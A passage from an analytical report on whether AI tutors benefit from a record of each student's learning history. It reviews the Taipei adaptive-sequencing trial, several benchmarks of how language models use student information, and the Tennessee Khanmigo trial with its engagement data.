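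To choose the next problem, the algorithm needs a rule for which difficulty suits which student. Chung and colleagues set this rule by hand as well, following the old teaching idea that work should be challenging but within reach. A student who still has more than 60% of her starting gap, $c_1$, to close should get an easy problem. Between 40% and 60% she should get a medium one, between 20% and 40% a hard one, and below 20% a very hard one. A problem at the matching difficulty scores 1, and each level of mismatch lowers the score by 0.25.

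If Mei is the fast candidate, 55% of her gap remains and a medium problem suits her. If she is the slow one, 89% remains and she should stay on easy problems. A medium problem has an expected score of 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 0.75 = 0.91, compared with 0.84 for an easy problem and 0.66 for a hard one, so she moves up. After six attempts, the easy problem would have scored higher than the medium one, 0.93 to 0.82.

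The real algorithm looks beyond the next problem. For each of the four difficulty levels, it simulates 50 possible futures of ten problems each, drawing a candidate at random at each step according to the current probabilities. It picks the level with the best average total, waits for the student's attempt, and plans again from the new estimate. The algorithm aims for a suitable difficulty and doesn't measure learning directly, so the researchers were relying on that difficulty to produce learning.

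### Whose history the algorithm needs

Some of the history this system uses comes from other students. Before the trial, Chung and colleagues ran simulations based on the pilot, which give a rough idea of how much each source contributes. The scores below are averages per problem, out of 1.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 0.578 |
| Adaptive, starting from arbitrary candidates | 0.843 |
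| Adaptive, starting from earlier students' curves | 0.926 |
| The same, plus a prediction for this student, without the language model's evidence | 0.935 |
| The same, plus a prediction for this student, with that evidence | 0.942 |
| Adaptive, starting from the student's true numbers | 0.982 |

The largest gain comes from adapting at all, which requires only the student's work in the current module. Knowing how other students learned adds 0.083. The prediction for this particular student adds 0.016, and less than half of that depends on a language model reading her code and chats. The prediction was only moderately accurate. In a test of 102 cases, it correctly classified 73 as fast or slow with the language model's evidence and 71 without it. Classifying every case as fast would have been correct for 56.

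These scores don't show how much students learn. The simulation assumes the researchers' equations are true, rewards an algorithm for reaching the difficulty they defined as suitable, and uses only ten test students. Still, the CK-12 tests of hints supported the same conclusion.

### The course and the exam

The course ran from January to the end of June 2025, in partnership with the city government and the American Institute in Taiwan. Each of its ten modules had a bank of 40 problems, and homework usually required 15. Students in both groups had to solve at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems per module. They had to finish the homework and pass the exam to earn a government-endorsed certificate, which they could use in college applications.

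The exam was a good test of unaided learning because students had only a pen and no digital devices. In two hours, they judged three statements about Python true or false, worked out what seven short programs would print, and wrote two programs by hand, one of which had to calculate when a man would finish a list of jobs before a date. The researchers wrote the exam themselves from the course material and hired outside graders to mark it. The exam was hard, and the fixed-sequence group averaged about 32 out of 100.

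The adaptive group scored 3.6 points higher on average, an effect of 0.156 SD, which would move a median student to about the 56th percentile. In the table, a p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the sequence had no effect.

| Students | Effect on exam score | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| All 770 in the main analysis | 0.156 SD | Standard error 0.072 (p = 0.031) |
| The 716 with full survey data, adjusted for background, school and grade | 0.150 SD | Standard error 0.067 |
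| Beginners in Python | 0.215 SD | p = 0.012 |
| Students with some experience | 0.008 SD | p = 0.941 |
| Less selective schools | 0.173 SD | p = 0.045 |
| More selective schools | 0.039 SD | p = 0.752 |

Chung and colleagues suggest that the personal sequence may narrow gaps between students. The pattern resembles Mindspark's. But a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another don't show that the effects differ. In direct tests, the difference in effect between beginners and experienced students fell just short of significance (p = 0.066), and the difference between types of school fell well short (p = 0.328).

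They also convert 0.15 SD into six to nine months of schooling by assuming students gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD in a school year. Angel Chung, who led the work, told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". The yearly figure comes from broad tests of general skills, while this exam covered a course that had just ended. Beginners can go from knowing no Python to writing short programs in five months, so a year's progress on such an exam would surely be much more than 0.3 SD, and 0.15 SD would represent much less than six months of schooling.

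### Exclusions and the size of the effect

Of the 1,047 students who enrolled, the researchers excluded 94 who didn't take the exam and 29 in a classroom where supervisors flagged cheating after a misunderstanding about the rules. They had registered both exclusions in advance. They also excluded 154 seniors, which they had not planned. The seniors took a faster course because they were about to graduate, and delays in connecting the platform kept the algorithm switched off for the first month, about half of their course.

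That is a sensible reason to expect a smaller effect among seniors, but less clearly a reason to drop them, since a school that buys such a system may also have trouble connecting it. With the seniors included, the effect falls to 0.116 SD (standard error 0.063) and is no longer statistically significant. The exclusions did at least remove similar shares of both groups, 26.7% of the fixed-sequence students and 26.2% of the adaptive ones.

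Even without the seniors, the 95% interval runs from about 0.015 to 0.297 SD, so the gain could be nearly as large as that of human tutoring or too small to matter. The researchers registered two primary analyses, one of the problem sequence and one of three teaching styles for the chatbot, which made no difference. A strict correction for two tests would require a p-value below 0.025, and the p-value for the problem sequence was 0.031. A trial of 770 students also has only about a 55% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.15 SD, and small trials that reach significance tend to overstate the effect.

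The lottery left one noticeable imbalance. In the adaptive group, 43.5% of students said they were taking the course to learn skills for the age of AI, compared with 32.0% in the other group. This is unlikely to explain the result, even though keener students might well do better in an exam, because the estimate of 0.150 SD is adjusted for motivation.

All the students were volunteers. The Hechinger Report points out that many were highly motivated, with well-educated parents and some coding experience, and that nobody knows whether the system would work as well for students who are behind at school. It also notes that the paper, posted in March 2026, had not yet been peer-reviewed.

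### Harder problems and longer practice

Both groups completed almost the same number of problems. According to The Hechinger Report, the adaptive group spent about three more minutes on each problem and practised for about an hour per module, while the other group practised for half an hour or less. Over ten modules, that is at least five extra hours. The adaptive group's chats with the tutor also received higher ratings, although everyone used the same chatbot.

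Chung and colleagues conclude that the sequence worked by keeping students engaged. Their mediation analysis split the effect into a part that passes through time on the platform (0.185 SD) and a part that doesn't (about −0.03 SD), so on this reading the extra time explains the whole gain. However, nobody assigned students to spend more or less time. A student who enjoys programming may both practise longer and score higher, and a moderate amount of such hidden influence would reduce the 0.185 SD estimate to zero. The researchers don't treat the split as necessarily causal.

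Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers, told the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* that the gains were "essentially free" because they needed no more instruction time or work from teachers. The institute helped fund the trial. The gains did take more of the students' time, and five more hours of practice might have raised scores in the fixed-sequence group too.

The adaptive group also got harder problems on average, which may be the most important objection for anyone deciding whether to keep a record. In the simulations, the fixed sequence was nine easy problems followed by two at each higher level. If the trial used a similar sequence, as its minimum requirements suggest, a student who already understood loops had to work through many easy questions about them. Part of the gain might then come from skipping problems that were too easy, which a school could achieve without a record by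 giving everyone harder homework.

Chung and colleagues tried to rule this out with data from the pilot, in which some students had received problems of random difficulty. They found no significant link between average difficulty and exam scores, but they had only 28 students. They estimated a gain of 0.417 SD for each extra level of difficulty, with a standard error of 0.358, so the true gain could easily be zero. But if the estimate were right, an increase of about a third of a level would account for the entire effect in the trial.

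They also argue that harder problems helped only the pilot students who already knew some Python, whereas beginners gained most in the trial. This would count against the objection if the pilot were reliable. But its results imply that one extra level of difficulty raises an experienced student's score by about 2.8 SD, more than Bloom's two sigma, which suggests that 28 people are too few for this analysis. A third group with a harder fixed sequence would have been a much better test.

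### Which kind of memory the trial tested

Everyone had the same chatbot, lectures and problem bank, so the difference in exam scores must come from the choice of problems or from chance. The trial is therefore a cleaner test of the outer loop than most earlier ones. It is also direct evidence that a student's record can be useful even when the AI that talks to the student has no access to it.

The trial doesn't show how far back a student's record has to go. The algorithm used the student's work in the current module, her work in earlier modules and her answers to a survey, and the trial didn't test any of these alone. Even using work from the current module requires storage, since students had a week or more for each module and would rarely finish it in one sitting. But the simulations suggest that a system that erased its records at the end of each module might have done nearly as well.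 Choosing between two fixed sequences of problems, one for beginners and one for everyone else, might also have done nearly as well, and would require only one survey answer.

The trial also did not test a chatbot with memory. The chatbot received neither the algorithm's estimate nor notes from earlier conversations, so the 0.156 SD result doesn't show whether it would have explained loops better if it had known that Mei struggled with conditionals in March. Chung told the Mack Institute that students often can't benefit from a chatbot because they don't know what to ask. Choosing the next problem for them avoids this difficulty without giving the chatbot more information about them.

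The adaptive system didn't need access to an outside gradebook. Students logged in through the city's e-learning system with accounts linked to their official academic records, but the researchers could see only de-identified information. The algorithm updated its estimates from the platform's own logs. People marked the exam on paper, so an error in those estimates could give Mei a week of unsuitable homework but couldn't directly change her mark.

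## Whether language models use what they are told about a student

The chatbot in the Taipei trial received Mei's current problem but not her history. Adding the history could help her only if it improved the chatbot's replies. Researchers can test part of this without students by giving a model different information and comparing its replies. These tests are inexpensive and can isolate the effect of one piece of information, but they can't measure whether students learn more.

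### Removing one piece of information at a time

*Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (Borchers and Shou, 2025) used logs from ten children who solved equations with a parent's help in Lynnette, a program that gives feedback on each step. The logs supplied 75 scenarios of about 30 seconds each. For each scenario, a language model received the equation, the child's right and wrong steps, any hints shown, the next step Lynnette suggested, the skills involved and the chat with the parent. The model then had to suggest three messages for the parent to send.

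Borchers and Shou made five more versions of each scenario, each leaving out one item: the right steps, the wrong steps, the hints, the suggested next step or the skills. They ran all six versions on GPT-4o and on a small and a larger Llama 3 model from Meta, and collected 1,350 replies.

They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They measured the average distance between the replies with and without an item such as the wrong steps. Then they shuffled the two sets of replies together 1,000 times and measured the distance between random pairs. They counted a model as adapting to an item if removing it moved the replies further apart than almost all the shuffles did.

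Only one of the 15 tests found a significant change, which was in the larger Llama model's replies when the child's wrong steps were missing (p = 0.035). Even that could be luck, since 15 independent tests would have a 54% chance of producing at least one significant result if the information had no effect on the replies. Borchers and Shou concluded that tutoring by language models was unlikely to match the learning benefits of established tutoring software.

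That conclusion goes too far, because the test seems very hard to pass. As described, the shuffling pairs replies about different equations. Two replies about 4x − 2 = 6 will usually resemble each other more than either resembles a reply about 2x + 1 = 5x + 10. Removing the wrong steps from the prompt could therefore change the advice considerably without the test detecting it. The p-values fit this explanation. If the removed items had no effect and the test worked properly, the values would spread evenly between 0 and 1, but ten of the 15 are above 0.99. A fairer test would compare the change with the difference between two replies to the same complete prompt.

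The items also overlap, so a model that doesn't receive the label "divide-const" can still infer from the suggested next step that the child needs to divide. All the information came from the current session, so the experiment didn't test long-term memory.

### Newer models and the next task

The version of GPT-4o in that experiment dates from November 2024. More recent studies have tested newer models but have not repeated the experiment. *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* (Steiner and Hochweber, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each model received a list of tasks on linear functions, along with which of them a student had mastered, and had to name every task the student was ready for.

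The correct answer follows from a map of prerequisites. A student is ready for a task if he has mastered everything it depends on but not the task itself. A reply counted as correct only if it named every task the student was ready for and no others.

| What the model received besides the mastered tasks | Exactly correct replies |
|---|---|
| Task descriptions | 61.3% |
| Task descriptions and an instruction to work out the prerequisites | 62.8% |
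| The prerequisites | 96.3% |
| Every possible combination of mastered tasks | 98.2% |

A model couldn't score 96.3% without using the list of mastered tasks, so these models can use information about a student. In the first two conditions, they lacked information about the course. Some prerequisites come from the order in which a curriculum teaches topics, and a model can't reliably infer that order from the tasks alone.

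These results don't make a strong case for giving the record to the AI, though. Steiner and Hochweber point out that ordinary code can compute the right tasks exactly from the prerequisites and the student's mastery. The models' recommendations also changed in about 15% of cases when the researchers listed the same tasks in a different order.

The evidence is more mixed on how models respond to a student than on how they pick a task. *Discerning minds or generic tutors?* (2025) found that models adapted their questions only weakly to whether a student's answer was right. *MUSE* (2026) used programming problems with several valid solutions to test whether tutors supported the one the student had in mind. When the tutor began by asking about the student's approach, support for correct ideas rose by 12 to 20 percentage points in three of the models. Asking didn't reliably help when the student's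 reasoning was wrong.

### Finding evidence, diagnosing and teaching

LongTutor, a benchmark published in 2026, comes closer to testing long-term memory. Its main test set has 1,000 cases annotated by people, each with 199 records of a student's past work. It scores three abilities separately. For Tom, *evidence* would mean finding his six attempts at multiplying by tens, *diagnosis* would mean judging from them that he hasn't mastered the skill, and *teaching* would mean responding to today's question in a way that suits him.

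Language models seem to find the right records about a student more easily than they diagnose the student correctly. In the tests reported in *OmniEdu* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 84% on finding evidence, but no model scored above about 54% on diagnosis. Liang and colleagues had themselves trained the two models that scored highest on diagnosis, partly on LongTutor material.

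In *RegulaTutor*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to help the model by adding software that retrieves relevant records, interprets them and sets a teaching policy, such as a step-by-step explanation after repeated errors. The table shows scores for five large models, first without the added software and then with it. The evidence and diagnosis scores are percentages, and a language model gave the teaching scores.

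| Model | Evidence | Diagnosis | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9 → 50.1 | 37.7 → 41.0 | 3.56 → 3.26 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57.4 → 75.6 | 45.5 → 37.6 | 3.41 → 3.92 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.2 → 46.0 | 25.8 → 33.5 | 3.05 → 3.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.5 → 52.3 | 48.2 → 49.1 | 3.11 → 3.33 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56.4 → 48.9 | 29.3 → 42.2 | 3.03 → 3.67 |

Success at one stage didn't guarantee success at the next. Gemini found much more of the evidence and its teaching score rose, but it diagnosed students less accurately. Li and colleagues also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with DeepTutor, a personalised tutoring system presented in *DeepTutor* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). DeepSeek's teaching score rose to 3.89, while its diagnosis score fell from 48.2% to 37.9%.

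Good teaching may not depend much on an accurate diagnosis, or the judge may have rewarded replies that merely sounded personal. Telling these explanations apart would require a trial with students. The scores also depend on the set-up (Liang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 77.5% on evidence and 1.89 on teaching), so only comparisons within one study mean much.

Tutoring over several weeks may be harder still. Edtech Insiders' *New Tutoring Benchmarks Continue to Reveal Gaps in AI Models* describes EduClaw-Bench, which tested AI tutors over 30 days with simulated students. Almost all of the systems, including some that used GPT-5.5, failed to tutor well throughout.

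### How many studies complete the chain

Most research on AI tutors doesn't reach these questions. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, coded about 88 studies of conversational tutors:

- 20 studies explicitly modelled what the learner knew or needed.
- 14 of those used the model of the learner to choose what the tutor did.
- 9 also had an explicit teaching policy and measured a later outcome for the learner or the task.

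By contrast, 62 had an explicit teaching policy and 77 evaluated teaching quality. Developers have evidently put more work into how a tutor should teach than into what it should know about the student. The figure of nine is also generous, because the outcome could be success on a task instead of learning, and the studies didn't have to use that outcome to update the model of the learner.

Adak and colleagues stress that building a component doesn't show that it works. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) similarly notes that few studies test whether a tutor's decisions depend on the learner's state.

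### A shared record with one writer

*IntelliCode* (David and Ghosh, 2025) describes a programming tutor that keeps its own record of each student. The record contains an estimate of the student's mastery of each topic and the uncertainty of that estimate, along with misconceptions, review dates, recent activity and written notes on longer trends. Every version has a timestamp, so a person can check what changed and when.

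Six components, which the designers call agents, share this record. They assess code, profile the student, give hints, choose problems, schedule reviews and encourage students who disengage. Each agent sends proposed changes to a central program, the orchestrator, rather than writing to the record itself. The orchestrator checks the proposals and saves them together in one update, which prevents two agents from overwriting each other's work.

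Suppose a student submits a recursive function, one that calls itself, without the base case that makes it stop. The assessment component runs the code and reports the failure. If the student has made this mistake repeatedly, the profiler proposes recording a misconception about stopping conditions. Once the orchestrator saves that record, the hint component can use it to choose a hint, and the component that picks problems can use it to adjust the next ones.

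The mastery estimate, $m$, runs from 0 to 1. After a correct solution it becomes

$$m + \alpha\, w_d\, w_r\,(1 - m)$$

and after a failure

$$m - \beta\,\frac{w_r}{w_d}\,m$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the change, $w_d$ is 0.8 for an easy problem, 1 for a medium one and 1.2 for a hard one, and $w_r$ gives older evidence less weight. Suppose $m$ is 0.5, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.2, and the evidence is fresh, so $w_r$ is 1. Solving a hard problem raises $m$ to 0.62. Failing a hard problem lowers it to 0.42, and failing an easy one lowers it further, to 0.375.

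The system then subtracts an amount for each hint, so the record accounts for the tutor's help. It also subtracts for slow work and smooths out sudden jumps. If it subtracts 0.02 per hint, a student who needed three hints to solve the hard problem gets 0.56 before smoothing.

In the version David and Ghosh describe, fixed rules run the profiler and choose the problems, while language models handle less predictable work such as hints and code review. So ordinary code does much of the record-keeping, even in a tutor built around memory. Even with only one writer, the record can be wrong. The orchestrator can reject a proposal in the wrong format, but a plausible mistake about the student could pass its checks.

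David and Ghosh ran ten simulated learning histories and report no tests on real students. In the simulations, estimated mastery rose by an average of 5.04%. The simulated students succeeded on 89.1% of the tasks for which they asked for hints, compared with 52.4% of tasks overall. These figures show that the system runs, but the simulation itself determines how students respond to hints. David and Ghosh also plan to measure learning gains, check whether the system treats students of different abilities fairly and remove components one at a time, but they report no results for these. They acknowledge that simulations can't replace studies with people.

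None of the studies above compared what students learned from the same AI tutor with and without long-term memory. Khan Academy's live tests come closest, but their conversation logs went back only 24 hours.

### When a profile misleads the tutor

Extra information about a student could also make a tutor worse. *Learning Context Matters* (Hatchett, Basu Mallick and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 50 invented calculus students, whose traits were generated from a standard questionnaire on motivation and study habits. One student, for example, believed that effort would pay off but gave up on dull material and felt anxious in exams. The model chose the five most important of 22 teaching strategies, given either the learning goal alone or the goal and the student's profile. It made each choice 100 times.

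With the profile, the model put more weight on learner-centred strategies, such as setting goals. This brought its choices closer to those of two calculus instructors, though it still favoured these strategies much less than they did. It also neglected some traits that the instructors considered relevant and changed its plan because of others that they considered unimportant. A tutor with a long profile may therefore adapt to the wrong part of it.

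The instructors are an imperfect standard. On average they agreed on only 2.13 of their five strategies, compared with about 1.1 expected by chance. They also considered one trait at a time, which probably drew more of their attention to the learner than a full profile and a calculus goal would have.

Hatchett and colleagues did not test whether a profile lowers a tutor's expectations, leads to stereotyped feedback or makes the tutor agree with a student too readily. Stereotyping is plausible. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) argues that language models have no mechanism for separating facts from stereotypes and accidental correlations. Lower expectations can even be part of the design. LearnLM's instructions in the UK trial called for simpler language when a student's predicted score was low. If the prediction was wrong, a capable student could have received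 a less thorough explanation because of his record. Researchers could check for this by giving a tutor identical work with a strong record, a weak record and no record, then comparing the feedback.

Li and colleagues built a partial safeguard into their software. It links each claim about a student to the supporting records and lists conclusions that the records don't justify. For instance, repeated errors may show that Tom finds multiplying by tens difficult, but not that he is unmotivated. Their tests didn't measure whether the safeguard stops a tutor from underestimating a student.

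## Khanmigo in the classroom over two years

An AI tutor can use information about a student only if the student talks to it. In a two-year trial at 18 middle schools in Tennessee, most students seldom talked to Khanmigo, even during daily sessions set aside for maths practice. Khanmigo also had very little information about them for most or all of the trial.

### What Khanmigo kept and saw

Khan Academy launched a test version of Khanmigo on 14 March 2023. It worked from the problem on the screen and did not have the student's record. Early additions gave it only a little more information. According to Khan Academy's *You help make Khanmigo better*, students could choose how long and complex its replies were, and it could read their computer code without them having to paste it in.

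Chats didn't carry over from one session to the next. In an undated request on Khan Academy's support site, *Khanmigo should store chat history between sessions, currently it refreshes to blank*, a user asked for chats to last at least a whole lesson so that students could refer back to earlier guidance. Khan Academy did store the chats, and parents could read their children's, but the AI started each new chat without access to earlier ones.

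Khan Academy's *New! Personalized AI Learning with Khanmigo Interests* describes one exception, an optional feature that infers a student's favourite topics from past chats, saves them and uses them in later sessions. The student can edit or delete the list. This is tutor-written memory, but it would record only that Tom likes football, not that he drops the zero in the second row.

The larger change came with the 2026 redesign, which gives Khanmigo information about the student's mastery of the current skill and its prerequisites. It also lets students look through their old chats, read a short summary of each and resume one where they left off. Khan Academy planned to extend the redesign to all its partner districts that summer.

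The redesign reached districts after the Tennessee trial had ended. However, Khan Academy was testing giving Khanmigo a student's history during the trial's second year, and it normally adopts changes that pass its tests. Khanmigo may therefore have had access to some Tennessee students' recent attempts by the spring of 2026.

### The Tennessee trial

Philip Oreopoulos of the University of Toronto and Nina Low of the consulting firm Charles River Associates ran the trial in Hamilton County, which includes Chattanooga, and report it in *One Click Away*. Students there who are behind in maths attend a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, from 2024 to 2026. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons. Of the 53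 clusters (each one grade in one school), 28 used Khan Academy.

In the usual lessons used for comparison, four schools used no software, four used only software, and ten combined software with teaching. No group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the AI.

The district gives all its students a maths test called MAP three times a year. Oreopoulos and Low compared scores at the end of each term, adjusting for scores at the start, which gave them 6,902 student-term observations. Students who catch up leave the remedial sessions, but the researchers kept them in the analysis because dropping them would have removed many of the students who gained most. By the last term, 40% of the sample no longer attended the sessions.

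| Period | Effect on MAP maths scores | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One term, averaged over five terms | 1.26 percentile ranks, or 0.040 SD | 0.60 percentile ranks, or 0.019 SD |
| First school year | 0.020 SD | 0.035 |
| Second school year | 0.084 SD | 0.041 |
| Both years, per school year | 0.062 SD | 0.035 |
| Second year, for a student who attended throughout | About 0.14 SD | About 0.07 |

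A gain of 1.3 percentile ranks would move a student from the 30th percentile to just above the 31st. The last row of the table scales up the second-year effect because students assigned to the programme attended for only about 61% of that year on average. If students kept benefiting after they left, the 0.14 SD figure is too high.

Even the average effect per term is only just significant, and a method better suited to a small number of clusters gives p = 0.051. The apparent improvement from the first year to the second could easily be chance. Oreopoulos and Low also registered Tennessee's annual state test as a main outcome but have not yet added those results. The state test will be a useful check because Khan Academy used MAP scores to choose students' practice, which might have prepared them especially well for MAP.

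### Why practice probably produced the gain

Each week, students assigned to Khan Academy practised on it for about 30 minutes, became proficient in 2.9 skills and had 1.7 chats with Khanmigo. Attendance at the remedial sessions was about 94% in both groups, so the practice replaced other remedial work.

Oreopoulos and Low think this practice accounts for most of the gain. Their main evidence is a comparison with Eames and colleagues (2026), who used the same test to estimate how much students learn per hour on Khan Academy without Khanmigo. That study found an average gain of 0.0047 SD per hour, or 0.0086 SD in classes that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. In the second year of the Tennessee trial, the gain was 0.0079 SD per hour.

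Students assigned to the programme practised for 10.8 hours that year. That much practice would produce a gain of 0.051 SD at the average rate from the earlier study, or 0.093 SD at the higher rate. The actual gain was 0.084 SD, so practice alone could explain all of it. But if the average rate is right, about 0.03 SD is unexplained. Khanmigo could account for that, as could the supervision in small groups, the explanation Oreopoulos and Low prefer. It could also be chance, since the standard error is 0.041 SD.

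Within the Khan Academy group, each extra skill brought to proficiency per week was associated with a score 0.015 SD higher. Each extra weekly chat was associated with a score 0.006 SD higher, but the difference was about zero among students who had mastered the same number of skills. Adjusting for skills could remove some of Khanmigo's benefit, because a tutor should raise scores by helping students master skills. Students may also have chatted more when they were struggling, which would hide some of the benefit. Still, at 1.7 chats a week, even the unadjusted figure comes to only about 0.01 SD.

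*Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the study found no extra benefit from the AI. The evidence points that way, though the trial couldn't prove it.

### What students typed

For 563 students in the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched every message to Khanmigo with the student's exercise logs. They divided the logs into 100,017 exercise sessions, each running from the start of one exercise to the start of the next.

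Nearly all the students (96%) messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median student sent no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised. The median student sent a message in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, only slightly more than the 14% for all sessions. Some of those messages may have come before the mistake, so the share of mistakes that led students to ask for help was probably lower. When students wrote in a session with a mistake, they typically sent three messages.

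The researchers sorted the messages into five kinds, using fixed rules for the simple ones and a language model for the rest. The examples are paraphrased.

| Kind of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A bare answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% | Asking what "perpendicular" means |
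| Little effort, or a request for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Off-task | 9.3% | Asking for an essay on the history of pizza |

The 14.5% understates how much students thought. Khanmigo teaches by asking questions, and a student who replies with the side lengths of a rectangle may have worked hard to find them. Oreopoulos and Low acknowledge that they can't tell such students from those who did the minimum. But students rarely put a question or an argument into their own words. The 14.5% comes to about 24 such messages per student, over an average of 45 days of practice. The typical student probably sent fewer, since a minority used Khanmigo much more than the rest.

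Use may well be lower outside Tennessee. Khan Academy reports that only around 15% of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it. The 96% figure from Tennessee counts anyone who ever sent a message, including by clicking a button, and students there had a supervised practice session every day.

For most of the trial, students opened Khanmigo by clicking an icon or a suggested prompt. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat open by itself shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in the share of sessions with a message, the share of sessions with a mistake that had a message, or the number of messages once a student had started. They compared the weeks before and after the switch without a control group, so they could have missed a small effect. But the result suggests that having to click wasn't the main thing keeping students away.

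### The learner record outside the chat

Khanmigo may have had little information about the students, but the Khan Academy platform used their records from the start. It automatically imported each student's latest MAP scores and used them to choose a starting level in four areas: algebra, number systems, geometry, and statistics and probability. A student who was well behind in geometry but not in algebra could get suitable exercises in both. Teachers could review and change these placements.

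Oreopoulos and Low attribute the gain to structured practice matched to each student's level, and that matching relied on a learner record. As in Taipei, the record shaped the exercises but not the chat. A school that bought a stateless chatbot without a platform that keeps such a record would leave out the part of the programme that probably produced most of the gain.

The trial doesn't show how much the record itself contributed, though. Students in the comparison grades often used adaptive software too, most commonly Waggle, and the Khan Academy sessions also differed from theirs in being organised the same way everywhere. Placement used only a few scores from a test the district was already giving, which are much less sensitive than a year of conversations.

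### Who starts the conversation

The message logs can support opposite conclusions about giving the tutor a memory. One is that memory does little good if students don't ask for help, because it can only improve conversations that take place. Suppose Khanmigo's help improves enough with a student's history to raise the share of students who get the next problem right by two percentage points. If students talk to Khanmigo in 14% of sessions, the average gain over all sessions is only about 0.3 points.

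The other possible conclusion is that students didn't ask because Khanmigo waited for them to start. A tutor that remembered Tom could open with "You got stuck on the second row on Tuesday. Shall we try the rectangle again?" He might answer that even if he would have ignored an empty chat box. Oreopoulos and Low write that they can't rule this out, and they list memory of the student, voice, vision and a more proactive tutor among the features that might get students to engage more.

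Human tutors use memory in this way. In Meyer's *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, a full-time maths tutor estimates that 40% of the job is remembering to ask about things like a student's novel or an upcoming language test, 40% is building confidence, and 20% is teaching maths. These are one person's rough figures, and the tutor was explaining why chatbots couldn't do the job. They also concern motivation more than diagnosis, which may be why the study in which familiar tutors did no better than rotating ones doesn't settle the matter. Its students already had a person in front of them, whereas the Tennessee students could ignore Khanmigo.

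A tutor without memory can still start a conversation by responding to a mistake on the screen. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the same district with a different program, NUMI. More than 6,000 students used it for one class period in March 2026. Half, chosen at random, had an AI tutor that stepped in after their first mistake and led them through the solution. After later mistakes, it alternated between doing this and letting them review the solution. The other students only saw a worked solution. The AI needed only the current problem and what the student had done in that session.

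The program also required a random half of the students to get three answers in a row right before they could move on. The researchers expected this rule to give students a reason to learn from the help. Under this rule, students with the AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. They needed about one fewer attempt to reach a correct answer but took nearly three minutes longer. About 42% of them typed at least one substantive message about the maths during that single class, though the program prompted them in several ways.

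A week later, 40.2% of the students with the AI correctly answered a question like those in the first exercise, compared with 37.0% of those without it (p = 0.065). The two groups did almost equally well on the equivalent question about a topic they hadn't practised. The first result is encouraging but weak evidence, because it is the clearest of several and rests on one question. For students who were free to move on, the AI made almost no difference a week later. The results after mistakes are also less reliable than a simple comparison of the two groups, because the AI affected which students made mistakes in the first place.

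In the version of the experiment without AI, the rule raised the share of students who got three in a row right in the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, but it didn't improve their scores a week later. A learner record that counted three in a row as mastery would have shown a large improvement that wasn't reflected in what students remembered.

NUMI suggests that a tutor can get students to talk without memory, but one class period is too short to show whether they would still cooperate after a hundred interruptions. Memory might help more by then. Students reached fewer later questions because of the extra time they spent with the AI, so Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest interrupting more selectively, when a student is likely to be stuck. A record of each student could help the tutor recognise those who usually correct their own mistakes, though their last few answers might be almost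 as useful.

Khan Academy has tested giving Khanmigo a student's history, but it measured what happened after tutoring, not whether more students sought tutoring. A better test would run for a whole term, with the tutor starting the conversation in both groups but allowed to mention earlier work in only one.

### Khan's account and his critics

In a 2023 talk, Khan Academy founder Sal Khan said that AI would bring probably the biggest positive transformation education had ever seen, by giving every student a personal tutor. By April 2026, he was calling Khanmigo "a non-event" for many students, according to Chalkbeat's *Sal Khan once said AI would revolutionize schools*. He compared it to sitting at the back of a classroom and waiting for students to ask him for help, which he said some would do but most wouldn't.

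In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan disagreed with readers who took this to mean that AI tutoring had failed. He wrote that the first version hadn't changed learning as much as many had hoped, but that it worked as designed for students who engaged with it. He thought the mistake was expecting students to recognise that they needed help and know how to ask for it. The redesigned tutor therefore prompts them to explain how they reached an answer, though they can still decline. When the Tennessee results came out, he told Chalkbeat, in *AI can help students learn new material*, that they put a "huge spotlight" on how much motivation matters.

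Khan's claim about the students who engaged is hard to check because they chose to use Khanmigo. He also points to gains on state tests in Newark, New Jersey, but credits them to students' use of Khan Academy, so they don't show what the tutor added.

Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher in Indiana who tried Khanmigo early on, told Chalkbeat that her students found it frustrating because it sometimes made mistakes and wouldn't give them the answer. She no longer uses it in class. Her district's superintendent was more positive and said students had become much better at asking it questions.

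Meyer, who writes about education technology, thinks Khan Academy has been wrong to blame students. DiCerbo, its chief learning officer, had said that students "aren't great at asking questions well". Meyer replies that children are among the most inquisitive beings on earth, and that the problem is more likely that chatbots are bad at inviting, understanding or answering their questions. He also describes how Khanmigo grew from a small icon in the corner into a chat that was always on, and asks why such a valuable tool had to be made so prominent. Audrey Watters, another long-standing critic, complains in Second Breakfast's *And I Would Have Gotten Away With It Too* that Sal Khan's promoters rarely ask what he has learned from earlier failures.

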